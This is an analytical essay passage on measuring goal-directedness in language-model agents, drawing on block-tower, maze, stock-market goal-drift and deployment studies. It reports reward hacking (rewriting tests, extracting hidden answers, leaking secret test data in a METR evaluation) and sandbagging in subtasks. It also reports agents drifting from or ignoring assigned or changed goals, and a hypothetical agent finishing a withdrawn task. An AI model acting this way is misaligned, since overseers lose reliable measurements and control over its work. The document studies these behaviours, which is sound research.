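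*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar gap between what reasoning models wrote about gathering information and what they did. The models chose a series of experiments, and 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. But how strongly a model leaned towards exploring had no detectable correlation with how new or rare its choices were. When the researchers gave models a tool that estimated uncertainty, the correlation became positive. This makes a lack of skill more likely than a lack of effort, because the models explored more effectively once they could tell which options were uncertain. That explanation doesn't apply to Gemini 1.5 Pro in the blocks experiment, because it could already tell that it needed more measurements.

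### The falling tower

Everitt and colleagues also ran a simpler test, which provides the closest link between goal-directedness and error recovery. The agent has to stack 15 blocks into one tower, which collapses at a height the testers set in advance. The testers then tell the agent that strong winds caused the collapse and that it can stop or start over. In one run, a GPT-4 model's tower collapsed at five blocks, and the model stopped, saying that the wind made building infeasible. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower collapsed at 11 blocks, and the model wrote that it was determined to finish and stacked all 15.

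On an ordinary benchmark, an agent that leaves an error unrepaired may be unable to repair it. Here, an agent that has just stacked five blocks can clearly do so again, and the message describes what went wrong. If the agent stops, it probably chose not to continue.

The researchers ranked the models by average height and by main goal-directedness score. The two rankings matched except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested, so the agreement covers only the other five. Average height is also an indirect measure of the decision to rebuild. An agent that gives up at five blocks loses ten blocks, while one that gives up at eleven loses only four, although both chose not to rebuild. The share of runs in which an agent starts again would measure that decision more directly.

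Stopping also isn't necessarily a fault. The agent has just been told that conditions are bad and that it may stop, and a developer might want it to stop. The test can show that one agent persists more than another, but someone still has to decide how much persistence the task called for.

The number of measurements each model took in the height-estimation task was another check. Psychologists use similar tests in which people can stop whenever they like and gain less from each further effort. The typical number of measurements again put the models in roughly the same order as the main score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. This raises the count just as determination would, and any recovery metric that gives credit for trying again has the same problem.

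Newer models do often try again after a failure. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents have to work out which tool does what, while 15% of their actions fail at random. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the failed action immediately in 71.8% of cases and eventually in 78.7%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually repeated it in 58.6% and 59.4%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, never repeated it immediately. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger models recognising a timeout as a random failure, while weaker ones conclude that they had the wrong tool and start searching again. A model that starts searching again hasn't given up on the goal, so a low retry rate is weaker evidence of low goal-directedness than stopping at the fallen tower is.

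High persistence can also make an agent worse at reaching its goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a game that psychologists designed to study people who stick with failing plans. The player tries to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Each net holds a single kind of animal, and the player loses the progress on a net by switching to another kind. The offers change over time, so switching is sometimes the better choice.

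Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, once in each, and filled fewer nets than people did. People persisted too long with their choices, but GPT-5 persisted even longer and filled an average of 36.7 nets, compared with 38.6 for people. When GPT-5 did switch, it chose the best alternative about as often as people did, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute its lower total to its persistence. Both models pursued the current net strongly but were less effective at filling many nets. If judged only on whether they carried on after a setback, they would have scored higher than an agent that filled more nets.

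### How the capability estimate can go wrong

The formula depends on a good estimate of what the agent could do, and the most serious risk is that the agent also holds back in the subtasks. The earlier agent scored 16 when its estimated capabilities predicted 18, which gave it a goal-directedness of 0.67. If it had held back in the subtasks and its real capabilities would have predicted 20, its goal-directedness would be (16 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.5. An agent that holds back equally in the subtasks and the full task would get a perfect goal-directedness score.

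Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that if this were false, every model would have scored close to one, or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. This is a reasonable defence against the extreme case in which models hold back equally on all tasks, but it doesn't rule out that they held back a little in the subtasks, which would make the published scores too high.

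The opposite error occurs if combining skills is itself a skill. An agent may measure well and build well but not see that it should measure before it builds, and the formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. This error is a bigger concern on more complicated tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole task. Models that are good at making single tool calls often fail at tasks that require a connected series of them, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of that gap to a lack of effort.

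A model may also be pursuing something besides the goal in its instructions. Developers train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 25 times. The formula scores this as low goal-directedness, though the model may be fully directed at a mixture of accuracy and speed. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to an animal that saves energy while looking for food.

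The researchers treat goal-directedness as a general trait, mainly because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. But all four tasks involve the same blocks and share several subtasks, so some agreement was to be expected. The researchers would like hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains. Harder tasks are also needed, because models that already score close to 1 leave little room to measure improvement.

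### Mazes, keys and internal maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B on moving through a grid to a marked square. The model sees the whole grid and chooses one step at a time. The study changes the agent's environment without making the task harder, then examines the model's internal activity to see whether bad moves come from bad information.

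The model chose a step on a shortest path 97% of the time in 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time in 15 by 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with accuracy falling from 100% on open floors to 67% in full mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect across 300 pairs of grids. A memorised list of steps would have failed after almost any of them, so this is good evidence of plasticity, the ability to reach an outcome from different starting positions. The experiment did not test persistence, because nothing disturbed the agent during a run.

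In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still succeeded in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key, but only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. The evidence is clearer from a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, while an indifferent agent would have done so in about half. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its success rate was 71% with the key and 76% without it, but with about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

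When the researchers hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness. As with the block heights, the problems appeared when the agent had to collect information itself.

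The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the content of each square from the model's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the grid. The probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. Its maps were imprecise, but even in the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right according to the map, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

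This is a useful way to separate goal-directedness from capability, but the evidence for that conclusion is not yet strong. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87% across grid sizes. If the model were acting on the decoded map, the map should have predicted them better. The researchers reply that the model's picture of the grid is uncertain, and that the decoded map does predict better when they allow for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as right. In open areas, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would count as right by chance even if the map were inaccurate. Without a comparison with scrambled maps, we can't tell how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

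The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing part of its internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. The move always changed when they replaced all the layers at once. The information can be read from the model's activity, but they have not shown which part of it guides the moves.

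Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, got further with a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They had it write programs with several steps, such as one that checks a list of words for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose combined output represents the next step. They could describe the step correctly from that output more than 90% of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began to write it. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step there, in code that suited the new language. This is causal evidence of something like an internal subgoal that can produce different actions in different settings.

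Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. It does not seem to carry the subgoal forward as a person holds an intention in mind, so it resembles the planner described earlier that starts afresh at each step. More importantly for reliability metrics, models of this size did not robustly continue past obstacles that the researchers planted. A model can therefore represent a subgoal internally and still fail to reach it when something goes wrong, so its behavior under those conditions still needs to be tested.

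### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

All of these experiments assume that an agent has some definite degree of goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard deny this, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness only describes how well an observer's model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the mouse could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and may take the same path in each case. They also imagine a maze in which every route ends in a black hole. All behaviour then leads to the same result, so a mouse seeking the black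 hole looks just like one wandering about. With two mice that each respond to what the other might do, the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Their separate objection to looking inside the system is that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This experiment is a weak analogy for the maze and coding studies, which examined activity in a single model while it worked, not the raw weights of many separately trained models. The copied subgoals in the coding study also changed what the model did, which is difficult to explain if the subgoals existed only in the observer's description. Still, a probe built for one model may be useless for another.

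Rajcic and Søgaard say that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid problems such as the black hole, because it takes into account what the agent is able to achieve. But the result still depends on how the observer defines the goal. Suppose the agent with a score of 16 and a goal-directedness of 0.67 made four measurements, while fully using its abilities would have taken 20 and scored 18. An observer who thinks the goal includes saving effort might subtract 0.1 per measurement, which changes the scores to 15.6 and 16. If no other strategy does better, the same behaviour now has a goal-directedness of (15.6 − 12) / (16 − 12) = 0.9.

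The best reply is that the score depends on the chosen goal, but not on the observer's opinion once that goal is fixed. The instructions asked for the tallest tower and set no limit on measurements, so anyone who accepts that goal and the same capability estimate will calculate the same score. Speed can be measured even though it similarly depends on a frame of reference. When two goals predict the same behaviour, a tester can often change the situation so that they predict different behaviour, for instance by penalising the agent for each measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

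This reply works when a tester has specified the goal. It doesn't help identify an agent's goal when nobody has specified one, and in that case the objection still mostly holds.

### Reliability metrics as substitutes

On their own, success rates, pass^k and time horizons cannot replace these measures, because they don't include an estimate of what the agent could have done. They would rank the agent that scored 17 above the one that scored 16, while the propensity definition ranks the agent that scored 16 higher.

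Fault robustness compares the same agent only with and without injected faults. The block world compares the full task with a separate building test, and that test's published log has the same 20% fault rates as the full task. Suppose an agent builds a given arrangement correctly 95% of the time without faults and 60% of the time with them. Its fault robustness is 0.63. If it also builds correctly 60% of the time within the full task, and does the rest of that task as well as it can, its goal-directedness is 1. Skill at recovering from faults counts as a capability in the block world, whereas under the behavioural definition it is a large part of goal-directedness.

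An error-recovery rate could come closer to measuring goal-directedness if testers counted only errors that the agent had noticed and had already shown it could repair, on tasks where it was free to stop. The falling tower case meets these conditions. Existing recovery rates also include errors that the agent missed or did not know how to fix.

Testers could also adapt the formula to benchmarks whose tasks have separate stages. Suppose a job has five stages, and an agent completes each one 95% of the time in isolation. If failures are independent, it should finish the whole job 77% of the time. If it finishes 60% of the time, and random actions never succeed, its goal-directedness is 0.60 / 0.77 = 0.78. Another agent that completes each stage 90% of the time and the whole job 50% of the time scores 0.50 / 0.59 = 0.85, despite its lower success rate. Part of the gap between predicted and actual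 success could come from difficulty in combining the stages, so testers would have to read the logs, as Everitt and colleagues did.

A calculation of this kind would also help explain the growth in time horizons. The best models of early 2025 already used nearly all of their measured ability on short tasks with a few blocks, so later models can have improved there only by becoming more capable. Models may use less of their ability on jobs that take hours, which would leave more room for goal-directedness to rise. To find out, testers would need to measure the stages of long jobs separately, for both old and new models.

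## Controlled experiments that change the goal: what is the agent aiming at?

Reliability tests change an agent's circumstances but not its goal. For example, a tool might time out or a customer might word a request differently. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a test of how well agents adapt, alters each task so that an approach that used to work now fails, but it keeps the objective the same. Passing shows that an agent reached the outcome somebody asked for, but not whether it would have stopped if that outcome no longer served a purpose. To find out, a tester has to change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes too.

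### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a standard test called outcome devaluation to separate goal-directed actions from habits. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless to the animal and let it press the lever again. If the animal presses less than before, it was pressing for the food, and if it presses just as much, it was pressing out of habit.

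In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters made a reward less valuable to mice by letting them fill up on it. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of liquid food it had earned in training. Before another, it filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed the lever significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They were about equally full both times, so the difference came from how much they valued the reward.

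The lever delivers nothing during these tests because food the animal no longer wants would punish pressing, and experimenters could then mistake a habit for a goal-directed action. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation, and had learned to associate their food with nausea. They went to the food tray less often, which showed that they no longer wanted the food, but they pressed the lever as much as other rats did. When the lever delivered food again, the rats that had received no second drug pressed it less, because the food now punished the habit.

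A habit can still lead to the same outcome when something disturbs the behaviour. If a rat that presses a lever out of habit reliably climbs over a barrier to reach it, the rat is goal-directed towards pressing the lever by the behavioural definition, though not towards food. Outcome devaluation is therefore mainly a way to find out which outcome the behaviour depends on. Everitt and colleagues list it among the tests of goal-directedness in people, but their block-building tasks do not include it.

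An AI agent does not get full or feel sick, and its goal usually comes from an instruction, so the nearest equivalent is to change the instruction or the facts that made the outcome worth pursuing. The maze experiment with the useless key did this on a small scale, and the agent usually left the key alone. But the door was missing from the start of each run, so the agent had not built up a habit of fetching the key.

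### Keeping a goal and switching goals

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. The instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. A competing goal, such as maximizing profit, required different stocks. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting.

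They measured *goal drift*, the tendency to move away from the assigned goal over time. Suppose an agent normally invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal, but only 60% when something pushes it away from that goal. Its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

In the first experiment, agents traded for 30 steps, each representing three months, while receiving emails and news articles that contained arguments for the competing goal but no instructions to change goals. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when agents were simply told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were simply told to minimize emissions. Drift fell to a low level when the instruction added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal".

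The second experiment is closer to outcome devaluation. The agent first pursued profit as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, profit no longer served that goal, and the agent had to notice this and switch. It then had ten steps to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The profit-seeking phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

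All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and it left only a small amount of the old stocks unsold in the hardest conditions. Without emails or articles pushing for profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

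This looks like habit, and Arike and colleagues tested three explanations. They first replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

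The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the real goal while they pursue the temporary one. To test this, the researchers had models continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy some of the wrong stocks when it took over from GPT-4o mini. These results give the explanation limited support, because few of the differences were statistically significant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

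Arike and colleagues conclude that copying is the main cause. If so, repeating what it did before can keep an agent on its goal in the experiment where the goal stays the same, but keeps it on the old goal in the experiment where the goal changes. A consistent record on a fixed task could therefore come from either goal-directedness or habit.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same stock market and added an experiment that reverses the goal. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original instruction to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change, and let the agent continue for ten more steps.

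| Model | 30 steps of pressure, same goal | After the goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Almost no drift | Switched reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Switched reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it | Almost no drift | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Kept the old goal |

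The models look different only when the goal changes. This is the clearest experimental evidence that an agent's steady pursuit of an assigned goal doesn't show whether it would follow a new one.

This result does not show that Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 cared about profit. The experimenters changed the instruction without telling the agent, whose record contained 15 steps of its own profit-seeking, so it may not have noticed the change. Menon and colleagues leave open whether the models missed the change or noticed and ignored it. In the rat experiment, the rats' avoidance of the food tray showed that the devaluation had worked. A similar check for agents would be to ask them what their current goal is before looking at what they do.

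However, an agent may know its goal and still not fully act on it. When newer models took over a long run in which GPT-4o mini had pursued the temporary goal, most of them identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Unclear instructions cause some of this drift. In a related test, GPT-5 mini stopped drifting once the instruction stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The setting also matters, as most of the models recovered well in a simulated emergency room where they had to put patients in order. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift well may be harder to correct.

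### An outcome that competes with the instruction

Soares and his critics disagreed about whether agents have goals that persist across instructions. If an agent kept returning to the same outcome when its instructions told it to pursue a different one, that would be evidence of such a goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this.

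The researchers gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one version, the instruction was to make a payment service fast by relying on a stored login check instead of checking the user again before each sensitive operation. Comments in the code argued that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. Another model read the agents' messages and judged these violations deliberate. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini drifted very little.

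Copying can't explain this result, because an agent that copied its earlier replies would have kept obeying the instruction. The difference between the two directions suggests that GPT-5 mini already had a preference for security. The preference seems to depend partly on the comments, though, since the agent drifted much less without them. GPT-5 mini may also have concluded that its employer would want the safer code, as a human programmer might after reading a colleague's warning.

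The preference also differs between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to the instruction in the payment service. In a test about personal data, Haiku drifted towards privacy and Grok drifted away from it.

### When users change their minds

Most of these experiments put agents under unusual pressure. In ordinary use, a goal changes because the user corrects a mistake or wants something else. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ordinary kind of change on 165 web tasks. A simulated user adds, corrects or withdraws part of the request about 60% of the way through.

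When the user corrected the request, Claude Opus 4.5 fulfilled the new version in just over half of the 165 tasks. Without the correction, it produced the right result in only four. Its behaviour therefore followed the change of goal at least some of the time. The open models tested did worse after updates. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey.

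In the comparison runs, the agent never received the update, so it is hard to say why the other half failed. The agent might have stuck to the old goal, or it might have been unable to do the task even with the full request. Running each task with the full request from the start would distinguish these explanations, just as Everitt and colleagues separate goal-directedness from capability.

More recent agents keep track of goals well on much longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game. Between 96% and 100% of their work served the current goal, including any approved changes to it. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of large projects, mostly because the scope had grown. An evaluator who scored agents on sticking to the plan would have counted this change as drift.

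However, these changes mostly extended the work, and an agent that is good at adding features may not be good at noticing that a task no longer serves its purpose. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this second ability with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change makes the result wrong, harmful or unjustified, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

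The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 got fewer than half. Some agents, when asked to cancel a flight and book a later one, cancelled first and only then found that no suitable seat was available. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to recognize when not to act was largely independent of general skill at solving tasks. If so, a longer time horizon is poor evidence that an agent will stop when finishing would do harm.

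Only some of these tasks resemble outcome devaluation. In 166 of the 263 pairs, the agent could have spotted the problem before starting, for instance because the request left out a necessary detail. Failing to ask about a missing detail is different from pursuing an outcome that has become worthless. The other 97 pairs are more relevant because the problem appears only after the agent starts work.

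*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews earlier work in which agents with high success rates adapted poorly or slowly after the objective changed mid-conversation. It concludes that there is still no standard criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal.

### Reward hacking and the time horizon

Sometimes an agent pursues an outcome other than the assigned one even though nobody changed the instruction. In *reward hacking*, it gets a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. The agent that rewrites the login tests, for example, converges on the score instead of the task. A high score and a completed task usually go together, so an ordinary success doesn't show which one the agent was aiming at.

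METR reported in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples of agents cheating in its own tests. It runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. METR's standard method counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated, even if the automatic grader gave it full marks.

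This decision can greatly change a time horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
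|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The rows differ in what counts as success. Cheating should count as failure if we want to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol converges on the intended outcome, but as success if we want to measure how well it converges on a high score. A time horizon can therefore measure goal-directedness only after somebody has chosen the goal.

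Counting cheating as failure also mixes a model's propensity to cheat into a measure of its capability. A model that steals the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The estimate also depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any cheating the reviewers miss still counts as success.

A few exploits do not prove that the model's goal is a high score. The model may take a shortcut because the honest solution is too hard, or it may misunderstand what the rules allow. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. The evidence would be stronger if the model looked for a new exploit whenever testers closed the last one, even on tasks it could easily solve honestly.

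### The withdrawn task

Suppose two agents each have a four-hour time horizon, and a company asks each to fix a login bug on an old website, a four-hour job. Halfway through, the company tells both agents that it is closing the site and no longer needs the fix. The first agent stops and reports how far it got. The second acknowledges the message, then finishes the repair.

Nobody could have predicted this from their equal horizons, because the benchmark never withdrew a task. Adding withdrawals would not help if the grader still checked only whether the site works. Suppose a new test consists of four-hour jobs and withdraws 20% of them. The first agent drops 95% of the withdrawn jobs and the second drops 5%. Each agent succeeds at half of the jobs it doesn't drop.

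| Grader's rule for withdrawn jobs | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success means the site works | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Success means the agent dropped the job | 59% | 41% |

Under the first rule, the agent that ignores the withdrawal looks more reliable. Under the second, it looks much worse.

Psychologists would say that the first agent passed a devaluation test and the second failed it. If passing is part of what goal-directedness means, then the two agents differ in goal-directedness even though their time horizons are equal, so the strong reading is false.

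A defender of the strong reading can reply that both agents are goal-directed but have different goals. The first aims at whatever the company currently wants, and the second aims at a working website. By the behavioural definition, the second agent's response to the withdrawal is even further evidence of goal-directedness, because the agent kept pursuing its goal through one more disturbance.

The reply is right that an agent can fail a devaluation test and still have a goal. The second agent could be acting out of habit, which a tester could check by undoing one of its edits after the withdrawal. If the agent notices and repairs the damage, it is converging on a working site, whereas habit is the better explanation if it only runs through its remaining steps.

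This reply isn't enough to defend the strong reading, because whichever target one chooses, the two agents have equal time horizons but differ in how widely they converge. The second agent converges on a working website despite a disturbance that stops the first, while only the first converges on what the company currently wants. The strong reading could hold at most for the goals and disturbances in the benchmark, and agents at work will meet others.

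## Observation of deployed agents: demand for reliability and unwanted persistence

Deployed agents encounter goals and disturbances that no benchmark contains. Records of their deployment also provide evidence about the commercial half of the argument, which assumes that developers pay for success on long tasks with disturbances. If they do, and if reliability is a form of goal-directedness, newer and more reliable agents should overcome more obstacles, including some that people put there on purpose.

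### How companies get reliable agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on the 86 responses about agents already in use or on trial. "Core technical performance" was the top priority for 38% of these respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

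This supports the premise, but less strongly than it seems to. The category combines reliability and robustness with scalability, but serving more customers at once is unrelated to convergence. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and companies that allow interviews.

These teams achieve reliability mostly by restricting what the agent can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another can read a company's live systems but not change them, so it writes bug reports for engineers to act on.

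Restrictions like these raise the success rate by removing disturbances or handing them to a person. They do not make the agent better at returning to an outcome after something goes wrong, so a company can pay for reliability without getting more goal-directedness. Similarly, the fixed script in the login example becomes perfectly reliable if every copy of the site is identical.

These companies don't usually train the models themselves, either. Fourteen of the 20 teams use models as the developer supplies them. They choose among the strongest models by trying them on their own work, which gives model developers an indirect reason to improve reliability. But a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, so some teams keep old models running. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that builders of software-engineering agents still named instability after model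 updates as a challenge between February and May 2026.

Users also want reliability, though not necessarily the kind that matters here. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, it asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had delivered it and what scared them. SmarterX, an AI research and education company, reports that 26.7% named hallucinations and unreliability as their top concern, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

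The survey's respondents were Claude users who had agreed to talk to Claude, and the concern is mostly about false answers. A chatbot that stops inventing legal cases becomes more reliable without recovering from an error or pursuing an outcome. The survey is therefore good evidence that users want correct answers, but weak evidence that they want persistence.

At least one developer, OpenAI, says that it trains for persistence itself, so we don't have to infer this from demand for reliability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes a research model that it trained to be highly persistent and diligent, and calls long persistence crucial for solving complex tasks. The research model was not meant for the public,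 so a commercial motive for training it this way is plausible but unproven.

Developers also train agents to stop. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which customers presumably want as well.

### Running time and time horizon

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works unattended in each turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

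METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models available in that period. The two figures are compatible because a time horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's running time. Running time also depends on how much users trust the agent and what they ask it to do. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition contributed.

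A long run may even be a bad sign. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 sets of code changes proposed by GitHub's coding agent. The agent's first run tended to take fewer steps when developers accepted the changes than when they didn't. This doesn't prove that persistence did harm, because hard tasks probably take more steps and fail more often. But it does mean that a longer run isn't evidence of a more reliable agent.

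Later figures from OpenAI are much larger, but they combine the running time of all of a worker's agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI worker's agents ran for 2.5 hours a day in June 2026, and the 99th-percentile worker's ran for 71 hours, the equivalent of about three agents running around the clock. These totals don't show how long any one agent worked without help.

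Estimates of how long delegated tasks would take a person are closer to a time horizon. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex, its coding agent, a task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the share at 25.6% for tasks of over eight hours, and notes that a model estimated the lengths from a small sample of users. These figures are based on the tasks people requested, whether or not the agent finished them.

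### Who corrects the mistakes

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect both changes if reliability and recovery were improving together.

But a fall in interventions, like a longer time horizon, doesn't show whether the agent repaired more of its mistakes or made fewer. Users also step in for other reasons. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements.

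Experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, twice the share among new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

Interruptions are only a small part of the help agents receive. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. In the Copilot study, 58% of proposed changes involved no human intervention, and the rest typically needed two rounds of it.

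A high success rate in ordinary use can't be credited to the agent alone, because the user may have spotted mistakes that the agent then fixed. The user usually supplies the goal as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

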